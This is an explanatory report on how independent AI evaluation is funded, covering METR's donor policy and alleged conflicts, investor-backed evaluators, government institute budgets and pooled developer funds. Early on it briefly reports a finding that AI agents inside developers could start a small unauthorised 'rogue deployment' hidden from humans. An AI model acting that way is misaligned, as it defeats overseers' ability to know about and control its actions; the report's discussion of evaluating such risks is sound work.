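An evaluator that takes no money from developers can't lose a contract over a harsh report. METR, the best-known evaluator to work on this principle, takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. In its appeal for donations, METR says it keeps its evaluations trustworthy by relying on "a wide range of independent donors".

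METR's ban on gifts from AI company employees is fairly new. When its founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, posted an appeal in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* in 2025, METR was open to such gifts, provided that the donors weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule probably costs METR some money, since many people at AI companies are well paid and interested in AI safety.

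### What METR gains by refusing

METR's main argument is that independent funding lets it choose its own research questions. It calls such funding "crucial for our ability to pursue the most promising research directions". A developer that hires an evaluator usually wants its own next model tested on its own schedule. In 2026 METR instead published a Frontier Risk Report on four rival companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't hide a large one from a company that was actively investigating.

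No single developer had an obvious reason to commission that study, although all four agreed to take part. METR now thinks periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for this kind of risk than tests of one model at its release. An evaluator that depended on contracts for pre-release tests would find it harder to act on such a conclusion, because it would be arguing against the service it sells.

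METR also judges developers' arguments about the safety of their own models. Barnes wrote that these arguments increasingly depend on fine details of how a company trained a model and designed its safeguards. Competent reviewers can disagree about such an argument more easily than about a benchmark score, so there is more room for a fee to influence the verdict, even unintentionally.

The other benefit of relying on donations is freedom to publish. METR has no developer fees to lose by publishing its findings, but it must still follow confidentiality agreements like the one that covered its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

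METR "does not accept compensation" for any of its risk assessments, which appear to include investigations like the one into the Hugging Face break-in. Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI, says she later sold all her shares in the company to avoid a real or perceived conflict with METR's work.

### Seventeen million dollars, then seventy-one

METR's first large grant came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at the conference organisation TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for Project Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR. The initiative's backers include the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, according to RAND (2024). RAND and METR promised to share their tools and methods so that new evaluators could start more cheaply.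 A company that sold evaluations would have less reason to help future competitors.

METR's contributions in 2024 totaled $13.6 million, according to a news digest on the jobs site Simplify. That is less than the Audacious grant, so METR can't have counted the full grant that year.

METR has since raised much more money. On 14 August 2026, according to its *Updates*, it announced commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months. It plans to spend the money on projects that include studying what agents can do on their own, tracking how far AI speeds up its own development, testing companies' monitoring systems and investigating incidents. The sum is nearly five times the $15 million or so that METR had sought for its three main workstreams in 2026, and would pay for almost five years of the testing programme estimated earlier at $14.5 million a year.

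The $71 million committed in six months may cover several years, and donors may not repeat an exceptional half-year, so one news report was wrong to treat it as an income of $142 million a year. The increase from $13.6 million is also smaller than it looks, because the $13.6 million counts contributions in a year, while the $71 million counts promises.

METR's named donors include the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) says some funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into AI risk research. METR's public list doesn't give amounts, so readers can't tell whether one or two donors provide most of the money.

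Some of METR's funding comes from governments. UK AISI is a donor, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose AI. Under the contract, METR advises the office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems.

### What the free tokens are worth

METR uses the free tokens it gets from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and other AI companies for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so they subsidize its work in general. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* says METR gets them "in exchange for helping to test their models", which comes close to payment in kind. In her 2025 appeal, Barnes gave free access as an example of how METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

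The value of the tokens does not seem to be public. The earlier estimates of $112,000 to $484,000 per model suggest that testing four models a year would cost roughly $450,000 to $1.9 million at list prices, or 3% to 14% of METR's contributions in 2024. The companies would spend much less, about $70,000 to $290,000 in total, if a dollar's worth of tokens costs them about 15 cents to produce, as Anthropic's average margin suggests.

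METR's other research would add to the cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which METR let each of six models spend up to $10,000 per run on trying to speed up the training of a small language model. One run for each model could therefore cost $60,000, though part of that would be for chips rather than tokens.

With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably buy the tokens for its evaluations if a company stopped giving them away, but the company would still control access to its unreleased models.

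### Donors who own part of a developer

METR's ban on gifts applies to companies and their employees, but not obviously to outside investors. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR ultimately depends on Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation owns shares in Anthropic. *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, published by Protos, describes the accusation, which Protos did not verify, and the replies.

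Protos, citing Forbes, reports that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million that November and later put it at no more than 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion. Moskovitz says the shares are "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit".

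The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, is the founding partner of Coefficient Giving, a separate grantmaking organisation. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Daniela Amodei, the sister of Anthropic's chief executive. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing doesn't show where the shares are, because it groups private investments into general categories.

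Bass infers that money from these sources supports METR and gives it a reason to go easy on Anthropic. This is the weakest part of his argument, because Protos cites no amount for any gift to METR from either organisation, and METR's public list names neither of them, although it also mentions "many others". However, in 2022, before METR became independent, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team. That sum is small compared with what METR has raised since.

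Even so, the worry about shareholding donors is reasonable. If the foundation holds the full 0.8%, a 1% fall in Anthropic's value would cost it about $77 million, more than the total donors promised METR in those six months. The charity would bear that loss, not Moskovitz himself, but the people who run it also care how much it can give away. On the other hand, someone who funds evaluators out of fear of AI presumably wants them to be strict. Protos reports no attempt by Moskovitz or either organisation to influence METR's findings.

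METR says in its conflict-of-interest policy, which Protos quotes, that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". It also promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it can't remove. These commitments wouldn't exclude a donor with shares in a developer. METR could answer much of the criticism by publishing the size of its largest gifts and asking those donors to declare their stakes in AI companies. Capping the share of its budget that any one donor may provide would also help.

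### Ties that have nothing to do with money

Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. Part of the argument is based on METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

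Several METR researchers used to work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Barnes defends hiring them on the grounds that METR has to keep up with the latest safety research to judge what companies claim, so it needs people who might otherwise work for those companies. That is a good reason to accept staff who used to work for developers, but a much weaker one for sharing a building or letting someone assess a company where a partner or close friend works. METR could change those arrangements without losing any expertise.

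### When money doesn't buy staff

At the start of August 2026, shortly before METR announced the $71 million, Barnes told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite having raised a lot of money. METR then had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report on the same interview, adds that Barnes would ideally make the team many times larger. She said METR could raise the money for this but couldn't find the people.

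A year earlier, in her 2025 appeal, she had told donors that fundraising limited recruitment to some degree because pay at AI companies was rising so fast. METR now offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", according to its *Careers* page. In its report on March to June 2026, it credits donors with helping it hire from leading PhD programmes and give permanent jobs to some of its best contractors. Donations did help METR hire for a while, but a nonprofit can't offer shares that might multiply in value, and high salaries don't increase the number of people with the right skills.

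The shortage affects the whole field. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, Irwin (2026) quotes the law professor Kevin Frazier as saying that very few people can answer the technical questions and the related questions about how AI companies govern themselves. A Massachusetts bill would require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months and compliance audits every year. METR already has six people inside Anthropic. If it placed a team of the same size at each of four more developers, it would need 30 people in total, nearly its entire staff in August.

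Evaluators all recruit from the same small group of people, however they are funded. In the short run, extra money may mostly raise salaries as evaluators outbid one another. Spending it on training new evaluators could do more good, but Irwin warns that training may take longer than many people realise.

If METR did manage to hire, its money would run out much sooner. The table shows how long $71 million would last if METR spent it only on pay, at the earlier estimate of $300,000 a year per person and at the highest salary it has advertised.

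| Staff | Pay per person | Total pay per year | $71 million lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | $300,000 | $10.5 million | 6.8 years |
| 35 | $503,000 | $17.6 million | 4 years |
| 105 | $503,000 | $52.8 million | 1.3 years |

A team three times as large would have to raise tens of millions of dollars in new gifts every year. Donors can stop giving for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, such as a change of interests or a fall in the stock market. Those whose wealth is in technology shares might all have to cut back at once, while developers would keep releasing models that need testing.

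### Investors as a substitute for donors

An evaluator can also avoid relying on developers by raising money from investors. Vals AI, whose benchmarks cover work such as legal research and financial analysis, did this in August 2026, raising $40 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, which valued Vals at $400 million, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised Vals.

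In *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), four of the firm's staff explain the investment by arguing that every market eventually needs an independent scorekeeper, because sellers know more than buyers and want to look good. Vals uses private test questions and limits how often anyone can run them, so that developers can't train their models to pass. It can report results within hours of getting access to a model. It also replaces tests that have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models, as it did in May with one of its finance benchmarks.

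Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation* reports Vals's claim that its revenue has grown eightfold compared with all of 2025 and that its team tripled in six months. Vals can offer employees shares, which METR can't. It also needs different skills than METR does, so its growth doesn't show that METR could have hired faster if it had been a business.

Investors expect a return, so Vals has to sell something, and its independence depends largely on who buys. A bank choosing between two models wants an accurate comparison. A developer that pays for tests of its own model may prefer a more lenient evaluator. Li and colleagues compare Vals to the credit rating agency Moody's and to financial auditors, but both are paid mostly by the companies they judge.

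Gray Swan, an AI security company that also raised $40 million, is closer to the developers. RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* reports that 11 recent system cards name it as a security evaluator, and that it will use some of the money to strengthen its relationships with frontier AI companies. Investors funded the expansion, but they will presumably want those relationships to produce revenue.

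Investors are also unlikely to fund research that has no customer. A law firm will pay to learn which model is best at legal research, because it can choose that model and save money. But it has little reason to pay for a study of whether agents inside Google could escape supervision. The answer may matter to the firm, but it can't do much about the problem alone, and anyone can read the result for free once METR publishes it.

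## The view that governments should fund evaluation as public infrastructure

People who want governments to fund AI evaluation argue that published test results are a public good, like street lighting and national defence, which governments pay for out of taxes. One person can use a public good without leaving less for others, and its provider can't easily exclude people who haven't paid. A study that anyone can read for free is therefore hard to sell, however useful it is.

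### Ten buyers and five tests

Suppose ten organisations, such as banks, hospitals and software companies, want to know what a new model can do. Five tests are available at $100,000 each. Some tests are more useful than others, but any given test is worth the same to all ten organisations.

| Test | Worth to one buyer | Worth to all ten |
|---|---|---|
| First | $150,000 | $1.5 million |
| Second | $80,000 | $800,000 |
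| Third | $40,000 | $400,000 |
| Fourth | $15,000 | $150,000 |
| Fifth | $5,000 | $50,000 |

The ten would buy four tests if they decided together, because each of those is worth more than $100,000 to the group. If they decide separately and the results are public, they get one at most. Once one of them has paid for the first test, the other nine can read the results for free, and nobody will pay $100,000 for a second test that is worth $80,000 to each of them. The three missing tests would have cost $300,000 and been worth $1.35 million to the group. Even the first test may come late, since every buyer would rather someone else paid for it.

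A buyer can keep its results secret to stop the others from reading them for free. But then each of the ten has to buy the first test itself, and together they spend $1 million to learn the same thing. Buying all four worthwhile tests once and sharing the results would have cost them $400,000 in total.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, think companies are already duplicating work in this way. Companies that don't trust public benchmarks have their own experts check a model's work, and what they learn rarely helps anyone else. Esposito and Zhang call this "redundant private substitution at enormous aggregate cost", though they don't estimate the cost. Some of this checking would be necessary anyway. A hospital, for example, has to know how a model performs on its own records.

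The example so far leaves out people who would never buy a test. If a model helps criminals break into a hospital's computers, patients suffer much of the harm. Suppose the fifth test would prevent $200,000 of such harm. It would be worth $250,000 to society, but the ten buyers would still refuse to pay for it, even together, because they would get only $50,000 of the benefit. A government can take the patients' losses into account.

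### "The Benchmark Ceiling"

Esposito and Zhang turn this argument into a simple model. Someone invests an amount I in a benchmark at a cost of C(I). The investment improves the benchmark's validity B, which is how well its scores reflect what models can really do, and society gains a value V(B). The investor receives only a fraction of that value, α, and so stops investing when

α × V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

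The left-hand side is what the investor gains from investing a little more, and the right-hand side is what that extra investment costs. The same equation without α gives the best stopping point for society. If α is 0.1, as it is for each of the ten buyers above, the investor stops when another dollar of spending would still bring society about $10 in benefits.

Esposito and Zhang assume that α is less than 1, and underinvestment follows directly from that assumption. The size of the shortfall depends on the real value of α, which they list as an open question. A developer might have a fairly high α, because it can use a benchmark to improve its models and advertise the score. Donors also pay for some evaluations that nobody could sell. The model is a good reason to expect too little spending, but it doesn't show how much a government should add.

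The paper's title refers to a second problem, the rising cost of replacing benchmarks that have become too easy. The cost rises because better models need harder questions, which few people can write.

As evidence, Esposito and Zhang use pay data on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. These experts earned about 15 to 25% more per hour for AI training and evaluation tasks than in their main jobs. Those with the scarcest skills and hardest tasks earned 35 to 50% more, so a doctor in this group who normally makes $150 an hour would get about $203 to $225. However, the data come from micro1, a company that supplies experts for this work and would gain if governments spent more on it. The data also cover only one platform, and expert pay is only part of the cost of making a good benchmark.

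Because benchmarks wear out, a single grant isn't enough. In the paper's model, next year's validity is

(1 − δ) × B + A

where δ is the share of validity that the benchmark loses in a year and A is what new questions add. If a benchmark starts at 100 and loses 40% a year, its owners have to add 40 each year just to keep it as good as it was. If the questions leak and the loss rises to 70%, they have to add 70.

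Esposito and Zhang want governments to found or expand evaluation institutes with permanent funding. Their examples are NIST, the American measurement and standards agency, and Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The institutes would maintain benchmarks for many kinds of capability, publish their methods and report regularly. They would have programmes to find and pay top experts, and the law would protect them from the companies whose models they test. Esposito and Zhang also propose a "benchmark observatory" to track how quickly benchmarks stop being useful and who controls them.

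### Which parts are public goods

Open methods and published results fit the definition best. Any number of evaluators can use Inspect, UK AISI's free software for running evaluations, without limiting one another's use of it.

Published test questions are also open to everyone, but they can be depleted, like a fishery, because they lose their value once they leak into training data.

An evaluator that keeps its questions secret can charge for their use, as Vals AI does, so held-out tasks aren't public goods in the strict sense. Esposito and Zhang call a good benchmark a public good but also recommend keeping its current questions secret. Their institutes would instead share with everyone the results and the procedures, such as how they choose experts, check for leaks and decide when to retire a question. In their model, a benchmark wears out faster if its questions are public, but publishing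 the procedures improves it by making its owners more accountable.

Confidential tests of unreleased models fit the definition of a public good least well, since only the developer and perhaps a government see the results. But the safety they produce can still be a public good. If a secret test leads software companies to fix a flaw before the model comes out, everyone who uses the software is safer, whether or not they paid for the test. The same argument is usually made for funding defence, and in both cases taxpayers can't easily check what they are getting.

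Expert time and computing are private goods, because an hour spent on one model can't be spent on another. A government can pay for more of them, but it has to compete with other buyers.

### Developers ask for public money

AI companies have made this argument themselves. In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, asked for advice on holding AI developers accountable. Anthropic replied in *Charting a path to AI accountability* that developing good evaluations takes significant resources and that more funding, "especially from government agencies", could help. It wanted governments to fund and help build tests for critical risks such as deception and autonomy.

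Anthropic had an interest in someone else paying, but the same submission also asked for rules that would cost it money or restrict what it could do, including mandatory outside testing before release and a confidential register of large training runs. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that OpenAI has more recently asked policymakers to give CAISI, the American institute, more money and support.

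### What Britain, America and Europe spend

Britain has the largest budget. The science ministry's research plans, DSIT (2025), allocate UK AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. According to a footnote, this is enough to maintain current operations. The same plans allocate £131 million in 2026/27 to the National Measurement System, a British counterpart to the measurement work that Esposito and Zhang take as their model. That is a little over twice UK AISI's budget for the same year.

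In October 2026 the British government added £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement doesn't give the period the money covers. If the government spread it evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, the institute would have £100 million a year.

This money pays for Britain's own testing operation. DSIT reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, employs over 100 technical staff and has access agreements with the major developers. The institute also funds outside work. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund with grants of up to £200,000 per project, enough for at least 25.

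The American budget is much smaller. Federal Budget IQ's *fy26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* reports that Congress set aside at least $55 million for AI work at NIST in the 2026 fiscal year, including up to $10 million for CAISI, which is part of NIST. AP puts the CAISI figure at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Since Britain has about a fifth of America's population, it spends roughly forty times as much per person. Americans can use whatever the British publish, so governments may be tempted to wait for each other to pay, much as the ten buyers were.

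The Trump administration has requested an increase in CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). CAISI would use the money to lead American testing of commercial AI for cyber, chemical and biological threats, study leading Chinese models and their weaknesses, and assess the state of AI progress. The same request would cut NIST's total budget, excluding projects that members of Congress chose, from $1,184 million to $854 million.

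In June a House committee approved a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would go further by giving CAISI a basis in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill proposes $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Even if it passes, Congress will normally have to provide the money in separate spending bills. The Senate's version of the relevant 2027 spending bill was still a committee draft on 12 November.

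The earlier estimate of $484,000 for testing one model, with newer benchmarks included, gives a rough idea of what these budgets could buy.

| Yearly budget | Amount | Evaluations if it paid for nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 | $10 million | about 21 |
| CAISI, requested for 2027 | $28 million | about 58 |
| UK AISI, planned before the extra £120 million | £60 million (about $80 million) | about 165 |
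| CAISI, under the House bill | $100 million | about 207 |

Staff would take up much of CAISI's $10 million. Twenty people at $300,000 a year each would cost $6 million, leaving enough for about eight evaluations. With the $28 million budget, the same team could run about 45.

The European Union mostly buys evaluation work from outside contractors. In 2025 its AI Office put out contracts worth €9.08 million, in six parts, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five parts each cover one kind of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and wider effects on society. For each risk, contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how the harm could happen and what level of capability should cause concern. They then build new tests, which will be private to the European Commission, according to its *ARTIFICIAL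 INTELLIGENCE ACT* tender notice. A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI won the weapons contract, and SecureBio, a member of the group, will write the biology tests (SecureBio, 2026).

These contracts help the Commission enforce its AI law, but outsiders can't use the tests. A university or newspaper that wants to check a model still has to pay for its own tests.

### Computing for researchers

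Governments can also help outside researchers by giving them computing power. According to ARI, a group that campaigns for responsible AI policy, one American spending bill includes $30 million in new money for the National AI Research Resource, which offers researchers and students computing, datasets and support. At the $2.50 an hour used earlier for an H100 chip, $30 million would pay for about 12 million chip-hours. Evaluating one architecture on The Well takes 960 chip-hours, so the money would cover about 12,500 such evaluations.

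However, the programme supports AI research in general, so evaluators would get only part of the money. Public chips are also of use mainly for models that researchers can download or train themselves. OpenAI doesn't release the weights of GPT-6 Astra, so researchers can't run it on a university computer. To test it, they have to buy tokens or get them free from the company.

OpenAI and Anthropic will give the British government's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in free model credits, and the Treasury is contributing £100 million. The lab's main job is to detect biological threats rather than evaluate models, but the arrangement shows that even a government may depend on developers for access to their models. A fund that bought tokens at the public price would make evaluators more independent, though only for models already on sale.

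### Scale AI and the division of labour

The US AI Safety Institute's 2025 agreement with Scale AI splits evaluation work between the state and a private company. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that Scale, whose main business is training data for AI, was the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on the institute's behalf. Developers of any size could volunteer a model, have it tested once and share the results with a network of AI institutes from ten countries.

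In theory, this is a sensible way to divide the costs. The government helps with the test design, which many developers can use, and presumably each developer pays for its own test. Sharing one set of results among ten countries would also avoid some of the duplication that Esposito and Zhang complain about.

But the agreement left it to developers to decide whether to share their results. If they share good results more readily than bad ones, governments will get too favourable a view of the models, and everyone else learns nothing from results that stay private. The subjects Scale AI mentioned, including maths, reasoning and coding, are also of obvious commercial interest. Scale promoted the tests partly as a way for developers to improve their models before release, which is a weak reason to spend public money.

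Scale also doubted that a government's own testing operation could meet demand. The UK has built one, UK AISI, at a cost of tens of millions of pounds a year. Such an institute may not be able to test every important model, since UK AISI has tested about 30 over several years.

If private evaluators run the tests, it's unclear what the government's own testers should do. Logan Koepke of the civil rights nonprofit Upturn raised this problem with AP, noting that AI companies are also being encouraged to hire evaluators themselves. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Clearances matter because officials who know secret details of weapons programmes can better judge whether a model's answers would help someone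 build a weapon.

A government can also make testing compulsory. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. A bill that Gottheimer introduced in November with the Republican Mike Lawler would instead require developers to submit certain models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review them and could extend that by another 30. If the NSA didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway, so a compulsory review would achieve little without enough money and staff to complete it.

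### Subsidising rich companies

Frontier developers could easily pay for these tests themselves. When taxpayers fund a test that Anthropic would otherwise have bought, they save Anthropic money. If the company then uses the results to improve Claude, taxpayers are also helping to develop its product.

A government can limit this subsidy by paying for work that developers have little reason to buy, such as open methods, independent checks of their claims and tests for harm to outsiders. It can also recover the cost through a levy on developers, since a government institute doesn't have to be funded from general taxation.

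CAISI's $10 million comes to about 3 cents per American, and $100 million would come to about 30 cents. Amounts this small make public funding easy to afford but no fairer, so people who accept the polluter-pays principle will still prefer a levy.

### New governments, new budgets

Governments can withdraw funding for political reasons. CAISI has had three names since February 2025, most recently the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In April 2026 it hired a director who was out within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. AP reports that the center still has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, so the public can't read the results of evaluations it pays for.

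Control of the centre has shifted too. AP describes it as an independent division of the Commerce Department, but two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some people told AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

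The usual remedy is to write an institute's existence, duties and funding into law, as Obernolte's bill aims to do, because a law is harder to reverse than a minister's decision. If lawmakers also required the institute to publish its results, officials could not quietly stop publishing them. Multi-year budgets also help. DSIT's plans run to 2029/30, although the ministry calls its figures a guide and reserves the right to move money between programmes.

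Elections can also bring more support. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. It is too early to know what this will mean for CAISI's budget. Private funding isn't necessarily steadier, since donors can lose interest and developers can drop an evaluator.

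### Competing for experts

Governments need the same scarce experts as AI companies but usually pay less. Even METR, with advertised salaries of up to $503,000, can't hire enough researchers. At that salary, CAISI's whole $10 million would pay for fewer than 20 people, even if it spent nothing on computing.

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, so low pay doesn't make hiring impossible. Some people will accept less money to do public service, see secret information or get early access to new models. But the headcount doesn't show how many of the best candidates turned the institute down, or how long those who joined will stay.

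Governments can also get around their pay scales by contracting with outside experts. The European Commission can buy SecureBio's expertise without employing its biologists, and CAISI has also given SecureBio a contract. But SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI too, so developers and two governments are relying on the same small organisation. If they all want its help at the same time, some of them will have to wait.

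### Governments have interests too

An evaluator that depends on the government has to worry about what the government wants. NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for CAISI. Two concern increasing the use of AI in the American economy and of American AI abroad, and another concerns tracking competition with China. The 2027 budget request lists "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors" as an aim. An institute with this mission might report flaws in Chinese models more readily than flaws in American ones.

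Critics told AP that officials could alter or play down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. AP doesn't report any case of this, but outsiders can't detect it when an institute publishes nothing. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, also worries that treating model safety as a national security issue will push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

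Intelligence agencies would also have a conflict of interest when evaluating models. The NSA, for example, protects American networks but also spies on foreign ones. If it discovered during a review that a model was good at finding unknown software flaws, it might want to use that skill before telling anyone who could fix the flaws.

The British government has commercial interests to consider. It tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic while accepting credits from them, and it wants Google DeepMind as a partner in the same biosecurity lab. It may not want to upset these companies, even if nobody tells UK AISI to change a result.

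Esposito and Zhang propose legal independence and published procedures to counter pressure from developers. The same measures would help against pressure from ministers. An institute with a fixed term for its director and a duty to publish would be harder to silence than one whose staff answer to the White House.

Testing by several countries offers further protection because their interests differ. If CAISI were too lenient with an American model, UK AISI or the European Commission could publish a different result. Governments would pay for some tests twice, but a second test by an evaluator with different interests isn't wasted the way ten identical private tests are. But UK AISI depends on access agreements with mostly American developers, and a company that disliked its findings might be slower to let it test the next model.

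## The view that developers should pay into a common fund they do not control

Anthropic hired Accenture directly, but in the long run it wants governments or a pooled fund to pay outside evaluators. A pooled fund takes money from several developers and passes it to evaluators through a body that no developer controls. Developers still pay for the risks they create, but a developer that dislikes a report can't punish the evaluator by hiring someone else next year.

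The evaluator in the earlier example earned $2 million a year from one developer and expected to lose $6 million in future fees by publishing a critical report. If a fund paid the same $2 million and assigned work according to quality, the evaluator would lose no fees by displeasing the developer. The evaluator would depend on the fund instead, so it matters a great deal who runs it. The fund's designers have to decide who pays in, how to set the charge, who holds the money, who picks the evaluator and who sees the results.

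### Three designs

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that the leading companies set up a voluntary AI Assessment Fund. Each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels of the time, that came to about $10 million to $50 million per company, which they compare to what a large American company pays its financial auditors. Donors could also contribute. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to stop working with a company after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

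Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could provide the initial money by expanding its AI Safety Fund. Companies and philanthropists already contribute to that fund voluntarily, and an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran it independently at first. A voluntary pool can start as soon as a few companies agree, but its members can cut their contributions or leave. The companies with the most to fear from an evaluator also have the strongest reason not to join.

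*Frontier AI Auditing* lists several ways to fund audits. Insurers could pay the auditors, or a regulator could run a funding pool. Businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated fields could contribute. An industry body or an independent organisation could also collect an industry-wide levy, and even a small levy might pay for a lot more auditing. The report singles out insurers and regulators as payers that deserve particular attention, but it recommends no model because there is little evidence on how well any of them works beyond a few studies, such as an experiment that assigned auditors at random.

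The most detailed plan is in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which calls for a law requiring companies to pay in advance. One body would decide which evaluators qualify as independent verification organizations (IVOs). A separately governed fund administrator would collect the money, assign the work and pay for it. Developers and IVOs would have no say in how the administrator is governed.

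To get an assignment, an IVO would submit a plan setting out the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence it needs. A committee of fixed-term members would first reject plans that fall short on expertise, staffing or security, then compare prices. If several evaluators qualified, the committee would rotate the work among them or hold a competition. The developer could object if it documented a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it couldn't pick a replacement. The administrator would pay in stages as the IVO collected its data, handed over its evidence and submitted its report. The IVO would earn no more for a favourable result or for finding extra failures.

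The developer and the body that licenses IVOs would receive the full report, and so would a regulator or court if something needed correcting. The public would get a short statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limitations. If a developer refused to hand over evidence, an arbitrator could make a binding decision. An IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding information.

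| | Koivula and Tlaie | *Frontier AI Auditing* | Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Leading AI companies, perhaps donors | Insurers, AI companies or business users | AI developers, later also businesses that use AI |
| Compulsory? | No | Depends on the option | Yes |
| Size of the charge | For example, 0.05% of AI capital spending | No rate proposed | A fee based on the work involved, on a sliding scale |
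| Who holds the money | An independent nonprofit | Depends on the option | A separately governed fund administrator |
| Who picks the evaluator | The fund | Depends on the option | A committee engaged by the administrator |
| Who sees the results | No rule proposed | No rule proposed for the fund | Developer and licensing body in full, the public in summary |

Kalkar and colleagues would split the fund into five accounts. The largest would presumably be for routine evaluations. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests and incident investigations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto that work. Another account would give grants for training, shared methods and new evaluators, and the last two would cover public reporting and administration. Two members of the team run an initiative that provides shared testing methods, so they have some stake in the grants.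 The reserve is a good idea regardless, because companies rarely want to pay for someone to recheck a favourable result.

### How accountants, drug companies and banks pay

Kalkar and colleagues take the idea of a compulsory charge from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and later amendments, companies and broker-dealers must fund the board through "accounting support fees" or face legal action. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees the board.

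The fee pays for the supervision of auditors, however, not for the audits. Each company still chooses and pays its own accounting firm. The PCAOB is therefore a precedent for a government making a whole industry pay for oversight, but not for a fund that picks the evaluators. Under a strict copy of it, developers would hire their own evaluators and pay a levy for someone to check the evaluators' work. Funding those checks would cost much less than funding every evaluation, and the arrangement is close to the "auditor of auditors" that *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends.

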